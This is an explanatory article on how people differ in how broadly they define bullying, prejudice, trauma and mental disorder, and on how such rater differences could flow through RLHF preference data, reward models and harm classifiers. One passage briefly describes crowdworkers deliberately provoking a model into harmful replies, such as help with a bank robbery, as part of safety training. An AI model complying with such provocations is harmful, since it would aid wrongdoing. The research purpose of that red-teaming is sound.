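# Differences in how broadly people define harm, and their effect on the ratings that train AI models

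## What harm-concept breadth is and how ratings train AI models

Harm-concept breadth is how wide a range of cases a person counts as bullying, trauma, prejudice or other forms of harm. Psychologists have begun to measure how people differ in it. In *Development and validation of the Harm Concept Breadth Scale*, McGrath and Haslam (2020) used a questionnaire of 40 very short stories. In one, a woman is walking through a shopping mall shortly before closing time when two African American men come toward her. Without realizing it, she clutches her purse and walks a little faster. Readers rate how much they agree that this is an example of prejudice, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree).

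Someone who thinks of prejudice as a hostile belief will probably disagree, since Dolly did nothing on purpose and may have no opinion of the men. Someone who thinks of it as any unequal reaction to race will probably agree, even if Dolly didn't notice her reaction. Both readers have understood the story. Among the 350 American online workers in McGrath and Haslam's first sample, the average rating across the ten prejudice stories was 4.32, with a standard deviation of 0.90. A person one standard deviation below the average therefore had a score of about 3.4, just on the disagreeing side of the midpoint, and a person one standard deviation above it had a score of about 5.2.

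Companies that build AI models collect large numbers of similar judgments and train the models on them. They pay people, here called raters, to say which of a chatbot's answers are offensive, unsafe or harmful. Raters often rely largely on their own sense of these words. When Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic trained an early assistant to be helpful and harmless, they chose not to define either term. They wrote in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that they mostly "simply let our crowdworkers interpret these concepts as they see fit". If raters with broad concepts of harm would judge the same answers differently from raters with narrow ones, the choice of raters may determine which concept the model learns.

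### Breadth, creep, values and feelings

Harm-concept breadth varies between people at one time, while concept creep is the widening of harm-related concepts across a society over time. *Concept Creep and Psychiatrization* (Haslam, Tse and De Deyne, 2021) gives racism as an example of creep. As violent bigotry declined, the concept came to include subtler forms of prejudice, such as the "implicit" kind in Dolly's story. Creep can occur without changing how people differ from one another. If every adult widened their concept of bullying by the same amount over thirty years, the concept would have crept considerably, but the same people would still hold the broadest version of it.

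Hengartner, Eymir and Haslam suggest in *Expanded definitions of psychopathology* (2026) that whatever predicts breadth in individuals may help to explain creep in societies. McGrath and Haslam are more cautious about drawing historical conclusions from a survey taken on one occasion. Breadth matters more than creep for AI training, because a company hires a particular set of people at a particular time. Creep matters when a developer reuses old ratings, which reflect usage in the year people made them.

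Breadth also differs from caring about harm. A person can believe that preventing harm is the most important thing in morality and still reserve the word "bullying" for repeated, deliberate cruelty, while someone who applies the word freely may put loyalty or fairness first. McGrath and Haslam say that breadth concerns the meanings of words, whereas harm-based morality concerns values and moral judgments. In their second sample, of 301 Americans, breadth correlated at 0.44 with the weight people gave to harm when judging right and wrong. The two measures therefore share a little under a fifth of their variance, so a person can easily be high on one and low on the other.

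The same researchers distinguish breadth from being upset by harm, an emotional reaction that psychologists measure under names such as empathic concern (sympathy for people who suffer) and harm avoidance. An experienced paramedic, for example, might classify many events as traumatic but stay calm through all of them.

### Milder cases and new kinds of case

A concept can be broad vertically or horizontally. According to Haslam and colleagues, researchers in the 1970s used "bullying" for aggression among children that was intentional, repeated and aimed at someone with less power. Vertical breadth means including milder cases, so a person might drop the requirement of repetition and count a single playground insult as bullying. Horizontal breadth means including new kinds of cases, such as office workers shunning a colleague, where both the people and the behavior are different. These cases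 need not be mild, since the shunning may go on for years and do more damage than the insult.

Vertical and horizontal breadth are related, but a person can be broad in one and not in the other. Hengartner and colleagues asked 414 people, most of them students at a Swiss university, about narcissistic personality disorder, a diagnosis centered on an exaggerated sense of one's own importance. They measured vertical breadth with five descriptions of the same traits, running from severe to well within the normal range, and recorded the mildest one that each participant still called a disorder. They measured horizontal breadth with descriptions of twelve different features, of which six belong to the official diagnosis and six, such as ambition and vanity, do not. The two scores correlated at 0.26. The correlation is clearly stronger, at about 0.5, among Americans asked about mental disorder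 in general. Even then, the two measures share only about a quarter of their variance, which is a reason not to treat breadth as a single trait.

The two kinds of breadth should also affect ratings differently. A rater with vertical breadth should flag weaker versions of content that everybody recognizes as harmful in its strong form. Differences in horizontal breadth should lead raters to disagree about whole types of content, which some might not flag however extreme the example.

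The breadth of a person's concept of harm does not determine whether it is correct. Another of McGrath and Haslam's stories concerns Danny, a fifteen-year-old who is finding it hard to make friends after his family moved to another state for his father's job. Whether this is trauma depends on the definition, and *The overlooked dimension of trauma* sets out two in current professional use. The American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, DSM-5, requires exposure to actual or threatened death, serious injury or sexual violence, which Danny's move clearly does not meet. The US government's Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration counts events that a person experiences as harmful or life-threatening and that have lasting adverse effects. Danny's move could qualify if he experienced it as harmful and it affected him for years. Raters who disagree about whether Danny's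 experience is trauma could therefore each cite an official definition.

Part of the disagreement over how broadly to define harm is about what the definition is for. *Does the Wide Reach of the “Trauma-informed” Model Exceed its Narrow Grasp?* distinguishes a narrow clinical category of trauma from a broad one used for moral and political purposes. A definition that suits a clinic deciding whom to treat may not suit a campaign against mistreatment, and vice versa.

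Broad concepts of harm also have both benefits and drawbacks. Haslam and colleagues credit them with bringing neglected suffering into view, because once people count serious neglect of a child as abuse, they can condemn it and act on it. They also list possible drawbacks, which are over-sensitivity to minor harms, the trivializing of severe ones, and limits on what people feel free to say. In *Broadened Concepts of Harm Appear Less Serious*, Dakin, McGrath and colleagues (2023) tested the trivializing effect in five studies with 1,819 Americans. Some participants learned about marginal examples of workplace bullying, trauma or sexual harassment, and others learned about severe ones. The researchers concluded that harms seem less serious when the concept is broadened. On mental illness, Haslam and Tse (2024) argue in *Public awareness of mental illness* that the public has become better at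 recognizing when illness is present and may have become worse at recognizing when it is absent. Lowering a threshold usually catches more real cases and more false ones, and whether it is worse to miss a real case or include a false one depends on the use.

### From ratings to a trained model

The standard way to train a chatbot on human judgments is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides the process into four stages. Developers first use supervised fine-tuning to train a language model to imitate example answers. They then collect preference data, and raters' views of harm enter at this stage. Next, they fit a reward model to those data, and finally they use the reward model to train the language model further.

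Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether Dolly's reaction was prejudiced. One answer says that it was, because racial bias often works without a person's awareness. The other says that wariness of strangers in an emptying mall is ordinary caution. A rater reads both and picks one. The resulting record contains the question, the preferred answer and the rejected answer. Preference data consist of many such records.

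In the Anthropic project, raters held open-ended conversations with a model and saw two replies at each step. Those working on helpfulness chose the better reply. Those working on harmlessness tried to provoke the model into bad behavior, for example by asking for help with a bank robbery, and chose the *more* harmful reply. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns against treating records of such choices as ground truth, because people make these judgments under particular instructions, in a cultural context and often in a hurry, and two reasonable raters may disagree.

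Developers cannot have raters judge every answer a model produces in training, so they use a reward model in their place. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how one is usually built. Engineers change the final part of a language model so that it outputs a single number, the score, instead of text. They then adjust the model until the preferred answers in the data tend to score higher than the rejected ones. To do this, they use a formula that relates the gap between two answers' scores to the probability that a person would prefer one answer over the other.

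Fitting a reward model also combines the raters' opinions, even when only one person judged each pair. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) treats this step as aggregation, meaning the use of a rule to turn many people's judgments into one signal. If most raters prefer the answer that calls Dolly prejudiced and a sizeable minority prefer the other, the reward model still gives each answer one score. The gap between the two scores reflects how lopsided the choices were, but it doesn't show who was in the minority or why.

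In the last stage, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. A penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from where it started. According to the same survey, when training puts heavy weight on reward, even a slight advantage for one answer can shift much of the model's output toward it, so that an error that looked minor in the reward model becomes a noticeable pattern in the model's answers. Some developers use a shortcut called direct preference optimization, which trains the language model directly on the raters' choices between pairs of answers, without a separate reward model.

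Developers also collect ratings of single items. A rater may give an answer or an online comment an absolute score for how harmful it is, say from 1 to 5, or a yes or no. Developers commonly use such ratings to train a classifier, a model that flags harmful text so that they can remove it from training data or block it before a user sees it. Bai and colleagues point to LaMDA, a Google dialogue model whose developers collected absolute ratings and used supervised learning instead of reinforcement learning. Developers also use yes/no questions to test a finished model. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) includes one such question, written for an AI judge instead of a person. The judge must consider whether a response is offensive or discriminatory, helps with a dangerous or illegal act, or gives weighty advice carelessly, and then say whether it is harmful.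 When several people rate one item, developers typically average the scores or take the majority's answer.

The rating format affects how much a rater's breadth can matter. A yes/no judgment of harm depends directly on where the rater draws the line, so raters with a broader concept should say yes more often. Absolute scores can differ in a similar way. In a pairwise comparison, the rater only picks which of two answers is worse. A rater who finds both harmful and a rater who finds neither harmful can make the same choice, and the reward model learns the same thing from both raters. Breadth affects the reward model only when it changes which answer the rater picks, as it might with the two answers about Dolly.

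It is well established that harm ratings can change a model's behavior. Bai and colleagues found that a model trained only on helpfulness choices was far easier to provoke into harmful replies than one trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness. Reward models trained mainly on one of the two qualities did much worse than chance at judging the other, so the question raters were asked greatly affected which replies scored well. But these results compare training with and without harm ratings, so they don't show what would have happened if different people had answered the same question.

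Human raters are also no longer the only source of these judgments. *Constitutional AI* (2022), another Anthropic project, kept human choices for helpfulness but used AI feedback to train for harmlessness. In the July 2026 system card for its model Claude Opus 5, Anthropic still lists preference selection and safety evaluation among its crowd workers' tasks. It describes the later stages of training as aimed at the values in a written constitution.

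The make-up of a rater pool therefore determines which concept of harm a model learns only if two conditions hold. People with different politics, levels of empathy or ages must draw the boundary of harm in different places, and enough of that difference must survive the instructions, the rating format, the aggregation and the later training to change what the model does. Psychologists can test the first condition with questionnaires alone. Testing the second requires following the ratings through to a trained model. Even a large difference between people could have little effect on the model if raters who disagree about what counts as harm mostly rank the same pairs of answers the same way.

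## How the breadth of harm concepts is measured

Psychologists need accurate questionnaires to show that people differ in how broadly they define harm. The Harm Concept Breadth Scale (HCBS), the source of the stories about Dolly and Danny, has 24 items, six each on bullying, prejudice, trauma and abuse. It replaced a rougher measure in which McGrath and Haslam, who had worked on both, saw several faults. The older measure's makers had decided beforehand which examples were narrow and which were broad, without a systematic way of writing or choosing them. Its six items were also too few to measure the breadth of any single concept reliably.

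### Building and scoring the scale

For the new scale, McGrath and Haslam started with six concepts that Haslam had used as case studies of concept creep in 2016. They dropped addiction and abuse because these might overlap with the others, and kept bullying, mental disorder, prejudice and trauma. For each, they reviewed how researchers had defined and measured it and charted how the definitions had widened over time to include milder cases and new kinds of cases. They then wrote 66 vignettes of 30 to 50 words each to sample this range of cases.

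The 350 people in the first sample rated the vignettes, and the researchers split them at random into two halves, using only one half to choose items. They dropped vignettes that did badly on several statistics at once, for instance because the answers hardly varied or were only weakly related to answers about other vignettes for the same concept. They kept ten for each concept. Items can correlate partly by chance in the group used to select them, so the researchers tested the remaining 40 on the other half of the sample, where the scale did slightly better than in the first.

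People read each story and rate a statement such as "I believe this is an example of bullying" from 1 to 6. The total score is the average of all 40 ratings, and each concept's subscale score is the average of its ten ratings.

The paper prints one example story for each concept, including the ones about Dolly and Danny. In the third story, Arlene is a salesperson whose colleagues like to play practical jokes on one another. The jokes embarrass her and she has asked the others to stop, but sometimes they still play one on her. In the fourth, Sara avoids all public speaking. She dreads walking on stage to collect her high school diploma and has asked whether the school can mail it to her. Here is how two imaginary respondents, Ruth and Karl, might rate the four stories.

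| Story | Concept | Ruth | Karl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arlene and the practical jokes | Bullying | 6 | 5 |
| Sara and the diploma | Mental disorder | 4 | 2 |
| Dolly and the purse | Prejudice | 5 | 3 |
| Danny and the new school | Trauma | 5 | 3 |
| Average | | 5.00 | 3.25 |

The average total score in the first sample was 4.15, with a standard deviation of 0.57. If Ruth and Karl answered all 40 stories this way, Ruth would score about one and a half standard deviations above the average, and Karl would score slightly further below it.

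McGrath and Haslam describe a broad concept as one that takes in more examples, but their score averages how strongly people agree, which is slightly different. Someone who answers 6 to half the stories and 1 to the rest scores 3.5, and so does someone who answers 3 to half and 4 to the rest. The score therefore doesn't distinguish a person with a sharp boundary from one who is unsure where it lies.

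The scores are useful for comparing people who have read the same stories, but they don't show how broad a concept is in absolute terms. Americans in the first sample averaged 4.58 for bullying and 3.53 for mental disorder, which could mean either that their concept of bullying is broader or that the bullying stories are clearer cases.

### Evidence for a general breadth factor

Cronbach's alpha, which has a maximum of 1, is the usual measure of how consistent the results from a set of items are. For the whole HCBS, it was between 0.87 and 0.90 in all three of McGrath and Haslam's samples, two of American online workers and one of psychology students in Australia. These values are high largely because the scale is long. If *k* is the number of items and *r* is the average correlation between two of them, alpha is roughly *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). The average correlation between two HCBS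 items in the first sample was only 0.17, which gives an alpha of 0.89 with 40 items but would give 0.71 with 12. The response to any one story therefore reveals little about a person, but the overall score is dependable because it combines so many responses. The ten-item subscales had alphas from 0.73 to 0.87.

A high alpha also doesn't establish that the items measure one thing. A 40-item scale could give consistent totals even if people had four separate tendencies, one per concept. Better evidence is that all four subscales correlated positively with one another in every sample. The correlations ranged from 0.23, between bullying and mental disorder among the students, to 0.50, between bullying and prejudice in the second American sample. Measurement error lowers correlations, and the standard correction would raise these two to about 0.30 and 0.59. McGrath and Haslam put some weight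 on the weaker correlation. Bullying and mental disorder have much less in common than bullying and prejudice, which both involve treating someone else badly, so people who define one broadly would be expected to define the other broadly too.

The researchers then fitted a second-order factor model. In this model, a person's ratings of the ten bullying stories reflect the breadth of their concept of bullying, and likewise for the other concepts. The breadth of all four concepts in turn reflects a single general factor, how broadly the person defines harm overall. The link to the general factor was strongest for bullying, with standardized loadings between 0.74 and 0.86, and weakest for mental disorder, at 0.46 to 0.59. Squaring these loadings shows that the general factor accounts for 55 to 74 percent of the differences in how broadly people define bullying, but only 21 to 35 percent for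 mental disorder, so it is a poor guide to what someone calls a mental disorder.

Different fit indices give different pictures of how well the model fits. The comparative fit index (CFI) measures how much of the misfit of a baseline model, in which no two items are related, the proposed model removes. The Tucker-Lewis index (TLI) works similarly but penalizes complexity. By convention, both should be above 0.95. For the HCBS, the CFI was well below that, at 0.81, 0.78 and 0.77 in the three samples, and the TLI was a little lower each time. Two other indices, which measure the size of the model's errors directly, met or nearly met their recommended limits. One of them, the standardized root mean square residual, was 0.06 or 0.07, which means that the model's predictions typically missed the observed correlations by about that much. The indices disagree largely because an error of 0.07 is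 small in itself but not small relative to correlations that average less than 0.20.

The low CFI is only weak evidence against a general factor. The model places more than 700 restrictions on the data, and nearly all of them concern how the 40 stories sort into four concepts. The general factor adds two, because its four loadings have to reproduce the six correlations among the concepts. The low CFI therefore mostly means that some stories are related in ways the four concepts don't capture. For example, two stories set in offices might draw similar answers because of the setting. McGrath and Haslam say that they wanted a diverse scale and weren't trying to optimize fit, which is reasonable, but they report no rival model. The model's fit is therefore little evidence for or against general breadth, and the case for it rests on the positive correlations between the subscales.

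### Breadth or a habit of agreeing

Those correlations could instead reflect acquiescence, the tendency of some people to agree with whatever statement is put to them. Every HCBS item has the same form, and agreeing always raises the score, so these people would score high on all four subscales, and the result would look just like a general factor. High scorers might also have wide categories for everything, harmful or not.

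McGrath and Haslam tested whether HCBS scores reflect a general tendency to use wide categories or a habit of saying yes. They used 17 yes/no questions about borderline members of harmless categories, adapted from a 1978 study, such as whether yeast is an animal, chess is a sport or a stove is a kitchen utensil. If either tendency explained the HCBS scores, they would correlate strongly with the number of yes answers. The correlation was 0.22 among the 301 Americans in the second sample and −0.12 among the Australian students, so students with broader harm concepts tended to have slightly narrower categories otherwise.

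The check was new and not very reliable (0.67 in one sample and 0.64 in the other), which would hide part of any true relationship, although correcting for this only raises the American figure to about 0.28. Its yes/no questions also can't detect a preference for the ends of a six-point scale, which would affect HCBS scores too. Nobody has explained the change of sign, though the researchers mention culture as a possibility, since half the students identified as Asian.

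Other results from the same surveys are more persuasive. In the second sample, people also rated how much loyalty, authority and purity mattered to their judgments of right and wrong, again on six-point scales where agreeing raises the score. A strong habit of agreeing should have produced positive correlations between these ratings and the HCBS, but the correlations were −0.02, −0.05 and −0.03. The yes/no category questions did correlate with all three, at 0.15 to 0.17, as expected if they partly measure indiscriminate yes-saying. A weak habit of agreeing could still affect the HCBS. Broad scorers lean liberal, and liberals tend to give these values less weight, which would make the correlations negative unless something such as a habit of agreeing offset it. As for wide categories, the students also sorted 30 entities, from a close friend to a coral reef, by how much moral concern they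 deserve. The extent of this "moral circle" had no significant relationship with the breadth of their harm concepts (a correlation of 0.10).

Acquiescence probably accounts for some of the score but not most of it. Including items on which agreement indicates a *narrow* concept would test this directly. *Definitional boundaries of discrimination* (Greenland, West and van Laar, 2022) takes a similar approach with a 15-item measure of how narrowly people define discrimination. Agreement indicates a narrow definition on twelve items, such as "A sensible person is not likely to be racist", and a broad one on the other three. In an analysis of answers from 572 people, the three reversed items formed a separate group. This might be because of their wording or their content, since two of the three say that racism is a present-day problem or that people don't point it out enough. Three items are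 too few to tell which, and the HCBS has no reversed items.

How much acquiescence, the habit of saying yes, matters for AI training depends on the rating format. Strictness, a rater's general tendency to give high harm ratings whatever the content, could come from this habit or from a broad concept of harm. Both have much the same effect on yes/no labels and absolute scores. In a pairwise comparison, the rater chooses between two responses, so a habit of saying yes has little effect. An HCBS score inflated by acquiescence would therefore overstate how much a person's choices in that format differ from other people's.

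### Scales for single concepts

Researchers studying a single concept have built more precise instruments. In *Individual differences in the expansiveness of mental disorder concepts*, Tse and Haslam (2023) developed separate scales for vertical and horizontal breadth, using American samples matched to the population on gender, age and race.

The vertical scale measures the mildest case that a person still considers a mental disorder. Participants see five versions of the same case on one page, from the most severe to the mildest, and say for each whether the person has a mental disorder. The number of yeses, from 0 to 5, is the score for that disorder. A pilot study with 201 people confirmed the intended order of severity, and the researchers then adjusted the wording to make the steps more even. The final scale covers seven disorders, including depression, generalized anxiety and binge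 eating. Participants counted an average of 2.8 to 3.7 of the five versions as disordered, depending on the disorder.

For the horizontal scale, Tse and Haslam took ten conditions that the American diagnostic manual recognizes and ten that it doesn't, such as jealousy, selfishness and impostor syndrome. They chose conditions on which earlier participants had disagreed, and kept fifteen after statistical selection. Gender dysphoria, the distress that can arise when a person's gender identity differs from their sex at birth, fitted worst. How people classified it was almost unrelated to how they classified the rest, with a loading of 0.15. Presumably their views about gender mattered more than their general sense of what a disorder is. If so, general breadth may be least informative about the most politically contested material, which AI developers also need raters to judge.

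Both scales have alphas of about 0.8 and come much closer than the HCBS to meeting the usual fit criteria. The vertical scale had a CFI and a TLI of 1.00, while the horizontal one had a CFI of 0.95 and a TLI of 0.93, just short of the recommended value. They fit better partly because each covers a single concept and the researchers had removed the items that fitted badly. Still, the results show that a scale made of short case descriptions can fit a simple model well.

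Scores on the HCBS mental disorder subscale correlated at 0.61 with the horizontal scale and at 0.49 with the vertical one. Tse and Haslam conclude that the HCBS measures only horizontal breadth. However, it seems to mix horizontal and vertical breadth, since McGrath and Haslam deliberately sampled milder cases as well as new kinds. Sara's story, for example, reads most naturally as a mild case of a familiar condition, social anxiety. The HCBS cannot separate the two types of breadth because it has no graded versions of the same case. Finding out whether a rater will flag weaker insults or whole new types of content would require separate measures.

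Tse and Haslam also tested whether the breadth scales just measure knowledge, since people who know more about psychiatry might recognize more disorders. Scores on two tests of mental health knowledge correlated with the breadth scales at only 0.17 to 0.22.

*Broad concepts of sexism predict polarized moral judgments of victims and perpetrators* (Chan and Haslam, 2019) measured how broadly 201 Americans understood sexual harassment and gender discrimination. The participants also read about a case of workplace sexism. The breadth of their concepts was the best predictor of how much moral concern they thought the female victim deserved and how responsible they held the male perpetrators, ahead of liberalism and gender, according to McGrath and Haslam. This is encouraging for predicting raters' judgments from a questionnaire, but it is one study with a preliminary scale. McGrath and Haslam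 say researchers still have to show that the HCBS predicts judgments better than politics, empathy and personality already do.

In *Does broadening one's concept of trauma undermine resilience?*, a measure of the breadth of people's trauma concepts was associated with how they responded to a disturbing film clip. Participants with broader concepts reacted with more intense negative emotions and were more likely to describe watching the clip as a personal trauma. The second result suggests that people apply the boundary they report on a questionnaire to their own experience. Because of the first, a person's breadth and their distress may be hard to separate when they judge upsetting material, as raters often do.

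In the discrimination measure by Greenland and colleagues, unlike all of these, people judge general rules instead of cases, such as whether one can call someone racist without knowing what they really meant. The researchers tested the measure on 373 students in Belgium. Some read about a charity manager who had seven qualified employees for five posts. He promoted the five of Belgian origin and passed over the two of Turkish origin, saying that they hadn't performed as well. Students with narrower definitions of discrimination were less likely to call this discrimination. Others read about a manager accused of overlooking the theft of charity funds, and how narrowly they defined discrimination made no significant difference to whether they called it embezzlement. So the measure reflects something specific to discrimination, not a general leniency toward wrongdoing.

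The measure may pick up attitudes as well as definitions. One item, "People should stop complaining about racism and just get on with their lives", expresses an attitude. In a British sample, scores correlated at 0.66 with a standard measure of racist attitudes. The link to the Peeters verdict remained when Greenland and colleagues controlled for those attitudes, so definitions do seem to contribute something beyond them. Scores showed no relationship with a tendency to give socially acceptable answers, but only about 57 people took both tests, too few to rule out a modest relationship.

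People may also use different rules for different kinds of discrimination. In research on Americans' definitions summarized by the sociology site The Society Pages, most participants thought of racism as intentional and targeted, but more often saw sexism and classism as unintentional or as unequal outcomes. A single score for "breadth of discrimination" would average over these differences. *Do Concepts Creep to the Left and the Right?* applies breadth measures to categories that are not mainly concerns of the left, such as terrorism and sexual deviance.

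### Category boundaries and beliefs about damage

The Words Can Harm Scale measures the belief that words can cause lasting psychological damage, whereas the previous scales measure, more or less directly, where people place the boundary of a category. Participants move a slider between 1 and 100 to show how far they agree with ten statements, such as "I could be left emotionally scarred by something I read." Pratt, Jones and colleagues (2026) validated it in *The Words Can Harm Scale* with 956 American adults who closely matched the population in age, gender and race. Anyone can now take the scale online and compare their answers with that sample.

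The scale had an alpha of 0.92 with only ten items. When 756 of the participants took it again two weeks later, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.80. McGrath and Haslam gave the HCBS to each of their samples only once, so their studies didn't test whether a person's HCBS score is equally stable. An AI developer who selected raters by their scores would need those scores to still be accurate a few weeks later.

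The Words Can Harm Scale has some of the same problems as the HCBS. Agreeing with any of its ten statements raises the score, so people who tend to agree with statements in general will score higher. A single-factor model fitted only moderately by one criterion (a CFI of 0.89) and badly by another. But the scale predicts related opinions. Scores correlated at 0.42 with support for trigger warnings, for instance, compared with 0.19 for liberal ideology.

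A person can believe that words can do damage without having broad concepts of harm, or have broad concepts without holding that belief. Someone may be convinced that a cruel remark can scar a child for life and still not call it bullying, because it happened once. Someone else may call Dolly's reaction prejudice without supposing that it did the two men any lasting harm. The two kinds of scale overlap in places. The Words Can Harm Scale includes the statement that a person could develop symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder from something they read, and anyone who agrees must have a fairly broad idea of what can cause trauma. Pratt and colleagues gave their participants more than a dozen other questionnaires, but none measured concept breadth, so their survey can't show how closely it is related to the belief that words can do damage.

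AI raters may have to answer questions about categories, such as whether a comment is bullying or hate speech, or about damage, such as whether a chatbot's answer could hurt the person reading it. The HCBS seems the better match for category questions, but its stories describe things that happen to people in malls, offices and schools. The Words Can Harm Scale covers speech and writing, which is mostly what chatbot raters judge, but a rater could score high on it and still apply the category labels narrowly.

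## Who holds broader concepts: politics, empathy, gender and age

People with broad concepts of harm are somewhat more likely to be liberal, sympathetic, anxious and female. They also tend to be slightly younger, although the age difference is smaller than complaints about oversensitive students suggest. The table gives the main correlations from McGrath and Haslam's two surveys with the HCBS, Tse and Haslam's two tests of their horizontal scale for mental disorder, and Pratt and colleagues' survey with the Words Can Harm Scale. A positive number means people with more of the trait scored higher, and a dash means the researchers reported no figure.

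| Trait | HCBS, 301 American online workers | HCBS, 339 Australian students | Mental disorder (horizontal), two samples of 298 Americans | Words Can Harm Scale, 956 Americans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal politics | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.17 and 0.14 | 0.29 |
| Harm-based morality | 0.44 | – | – | – |
| Empathic concern | – | 0.21 | – | 0.32 |
| Perspective-taking | – | 0.01 | – | – |
| Negative emotionality | – | 0.20 | – | 0.18 |
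| Being female | 0.16 | 0.24 | not significant | 0.19 |
| Being older | −0.10 (not significant) | – | −0.11 (not significant) and −0.19 | −0.10 |

McGrath and Haslam reported gender as a difference between averages, which converts to the correlations shown here.

### Politics

The American online workers described their politics on a six-point scale from extremely conservative to extremely liberal. McGrath and Haslam had predicted that liberalism would be particularly strongly linked to broader concepts of harm. They reasoned that liberals base morality almost entirely on harm and fairness, while conservatives also give weight to other values. They also reasoned that broader concepts extend protection to more people, which suits a liberal social agenda. As they predicted, more liberal workers held broader concepts, with a correlation of 0.40, but the correlation was only 0.16 among the Australian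 students, who answered the same question.

Politics predicted only horizontal breadth in Tse and Haslam's samples. Liberals classified more kinds of condition as mental disorders, but they didn't set a significantly lower threshold of severity for familiar disorders (correlations of 0.08 and 0.05). If other harms followed the same pattern, liberal and conservative raters would disagree mainly about which types of content to flag, and less about how severe the content must be. This is a guess from one concept, though, and for some concepts outside the HCBS, conservatives hold the broader definitions.

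Comparing a liberal with a conservative shows how much one can infer about people's concepts of harm from their politics. The liberal is one standard deviation above the American sample's average in liberalism, at about 5.4 on the six-point scale, and the conservative is one standard deviation below it, at about 2.4. The comparison assumes that politics and breadth follow a joint normal distribution, with breadth measured in standard deviations from the average.

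1. With a correlation of *r*, the liberal's expected breadth is +*r* and the conservative's is −*r*. At 0.40, the expected gap between them is 0.80.
2. People with the same politics still differ in breadth, with a standard deviation of √(1 − *r*²). At 0.40, this is √0.84, or 0.917.
3. The gap between two such people varies more than either person's score does, by a factor of √2, which gives a standard deviation of 1.296.
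4. The expected gap is therefore 0.80 / 1.296 = 0.617 standard deviations above zero. In a normal distribution, 73 percent of cases lie above the point where the gap is zero.

The liberal has the broader concepts 73 percent of the time. At the Australian correlation of 0.16, the expected gap is 0.32 and its standard deviation is 1.396. The ratio of the two is 0.229, so the liberal has the broader concepts only 59 percent of the time.

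Group averages are far more predictable, so a trait that only weakly predicts one rater's views can still shift the average of a large pool. Suppose a developer recruited fifty people like the liberal and fifty like the conservative. Averaging over fifty people divides the standard deviation of the gap by √50, or about 7, so even at a correlation of 0.16 the liberal group would have the broader average about 95 percent of the time.

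### Why the American and Australian results differ

The difference between 0.40 and 0.16 is unlikely to be due to chance, because the 95 percent confidence intervals don't overlap. They run from 0.30 to 0.49 for the Americans and from 0.05 to 0.26 for the students.

The students were politically more alike than the Americans, which explains part of the gap between the two groups' correlations. A correlation shrinks when a sample contains few people from either end of the range, just as height would predict basketball skill less well among people who are all about six feet tall. McGrath and Haslam's paper reports a standard deviation of 0.10 for the students' politics, which is impossible for whole-number answers that average 4.20. Its regression coefficients imply a figure close to 1.0, compared with 1.46 for the Americans. The standard correction suggests that if the students had been as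 politically varied as the Americans, their correlation would have been about 0.23, closing about a third of the gap.

The wording of the question may have weakened the link further. Australia's Liberal Party is its main center-right party, so some students may have been unsure what "liberal" meant on a scale from "conservative" to "liberal". The students were also younger, at about 20 on average compared with 36 for the Americans. Three quarters of the students were women and half identified as Asian, while slightly more than half of the Americans were men. American politics may also divide people over prejudice and trauma more sharply than Australian politics does, but the two samples differ in too many ways to show which difference matters.

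The American figure may be somewhat high. Pratt and colleagues found a correlation of 0.29 in a more representative sample, though it was with the belief that words do damage, not with breadth itself. A correlation between 0.3 and 0.4 seems a reasonable guess for overall breadth among Americans. Given the student result, the same figure may not hold for raters in other countries.

### Harm-based morality and empathy

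Harm-based morality has the highest correlation in the table. In Chan and Haslam's study of sexism, it was also the strongest predictor of how broad people's concepts were. Some of this may come from similarity between the questionnaires. The morality questionnaire asks how relevant it is "whether or not someone suffered emotionally", and in several of the HCBS stories the only possible harm is emotional. In one, for instance, Arlene's colleagues embarrass her with practical jokes.

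Breadth is linked to only some kinds of empathy. The Australian students completed a questionnaire that divides empathy into four parts: empathic concern (sympathy), perspective-taking (the habit of trying to see things from another person's point of view), fantasy (putting oneself in the place of characters in books and films), and personal distress (becoming anxious when someone else is hurt or in danger). Breadth correlated at 0.21 with empathic concern and at 0.01 with perspective-taking.

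A gap that size is too large to be chance in a sample of 339, particularly since students with more empathic concern also tended to take others' perspectives more often (a correlation of 0.46). The paper's correlations can be used to separate the two traits. Empathic concern still correlates with breadth at about 0.23 among students with equal perspective-taking. Among students with equal empathic concern, those who take others' perspectives more often have, if anything, slightly narrower concepts (a correlation of about −0.10).

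McGrath and Haslam conclude that breadth draws on feeling for others rather than thinking about them. Open-mindedness, a personality trait that includes intellectual curiosity, also had no significant link with breadth, which fits this account. Feeling may matter more because people usually sympathize with the person who is suffering but can take the perspective of anyone in the story. A reader who imagines how Arlene feels may be more inclined to call the jokes bullying, but less inclined if they also imagine that her colleagues see the jokes as ordinary office fun.

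The other two parts of empathy fit this account less well. McGrath and Haslam list personal distress, which is entirely a matter of feeling, among the emotional traits that support their conclusion, but its correlation with breadth was only 0.10 and not significant. Fantasy, which requires imagination, had a significant correlation of 0.16. That correlation falls to about 0.07 among students with equal empathic concern, so most of it probably reflects sympathy.

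Empathic concern also correlated with the Words Can Harm Scale (0.32). In both surveys people rated their own sympathy, so the results may partly reflect how people like to see themselves. Sherwood (2025), a doctoral dissertation, tried to test whether empathy causes people to broaden their concepts by raising participants' empathy in an experiment. Overall, the treatment affected support for broadening the concept of prejudice but not the other concepts, and people who were already high in empathy responded to it more. There is therefore good evidence that sympathetic people tend to have broader concepts, but only limited evidence that making people more sympathetic broadens their concepts.

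### Concern for oneself

McGrath and Haslam tested whether people with broad concepts are fragile or preoccupied with their own grievances, as critics of concept creep often portray them. They asked the American workers how strongly they react to injustice in different roles. Breadth correlated at 0.18 with sensitivity to seeing others treated unjustly and at 0.17 with discomfort at benefiting from injustice, but at only 0.03 with sensitivity to being a victim oneself.

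Other studies give more support to the critics. Earlier work by the same group, using the rougher 24-item measure, did find a link between concept breadth and sensitivity to being a victim. In *Concept Creepers*, Haslam, McGrath and colleagues report two studies in which most predictors of breadth were prosocial traits such as empathy, but entitlement and vulnerability also predicted it. Pratt and colleagues found a correlation of 0.24 between the belief that words can harm and a tendency to see oneself as a victim in dealings with other people.

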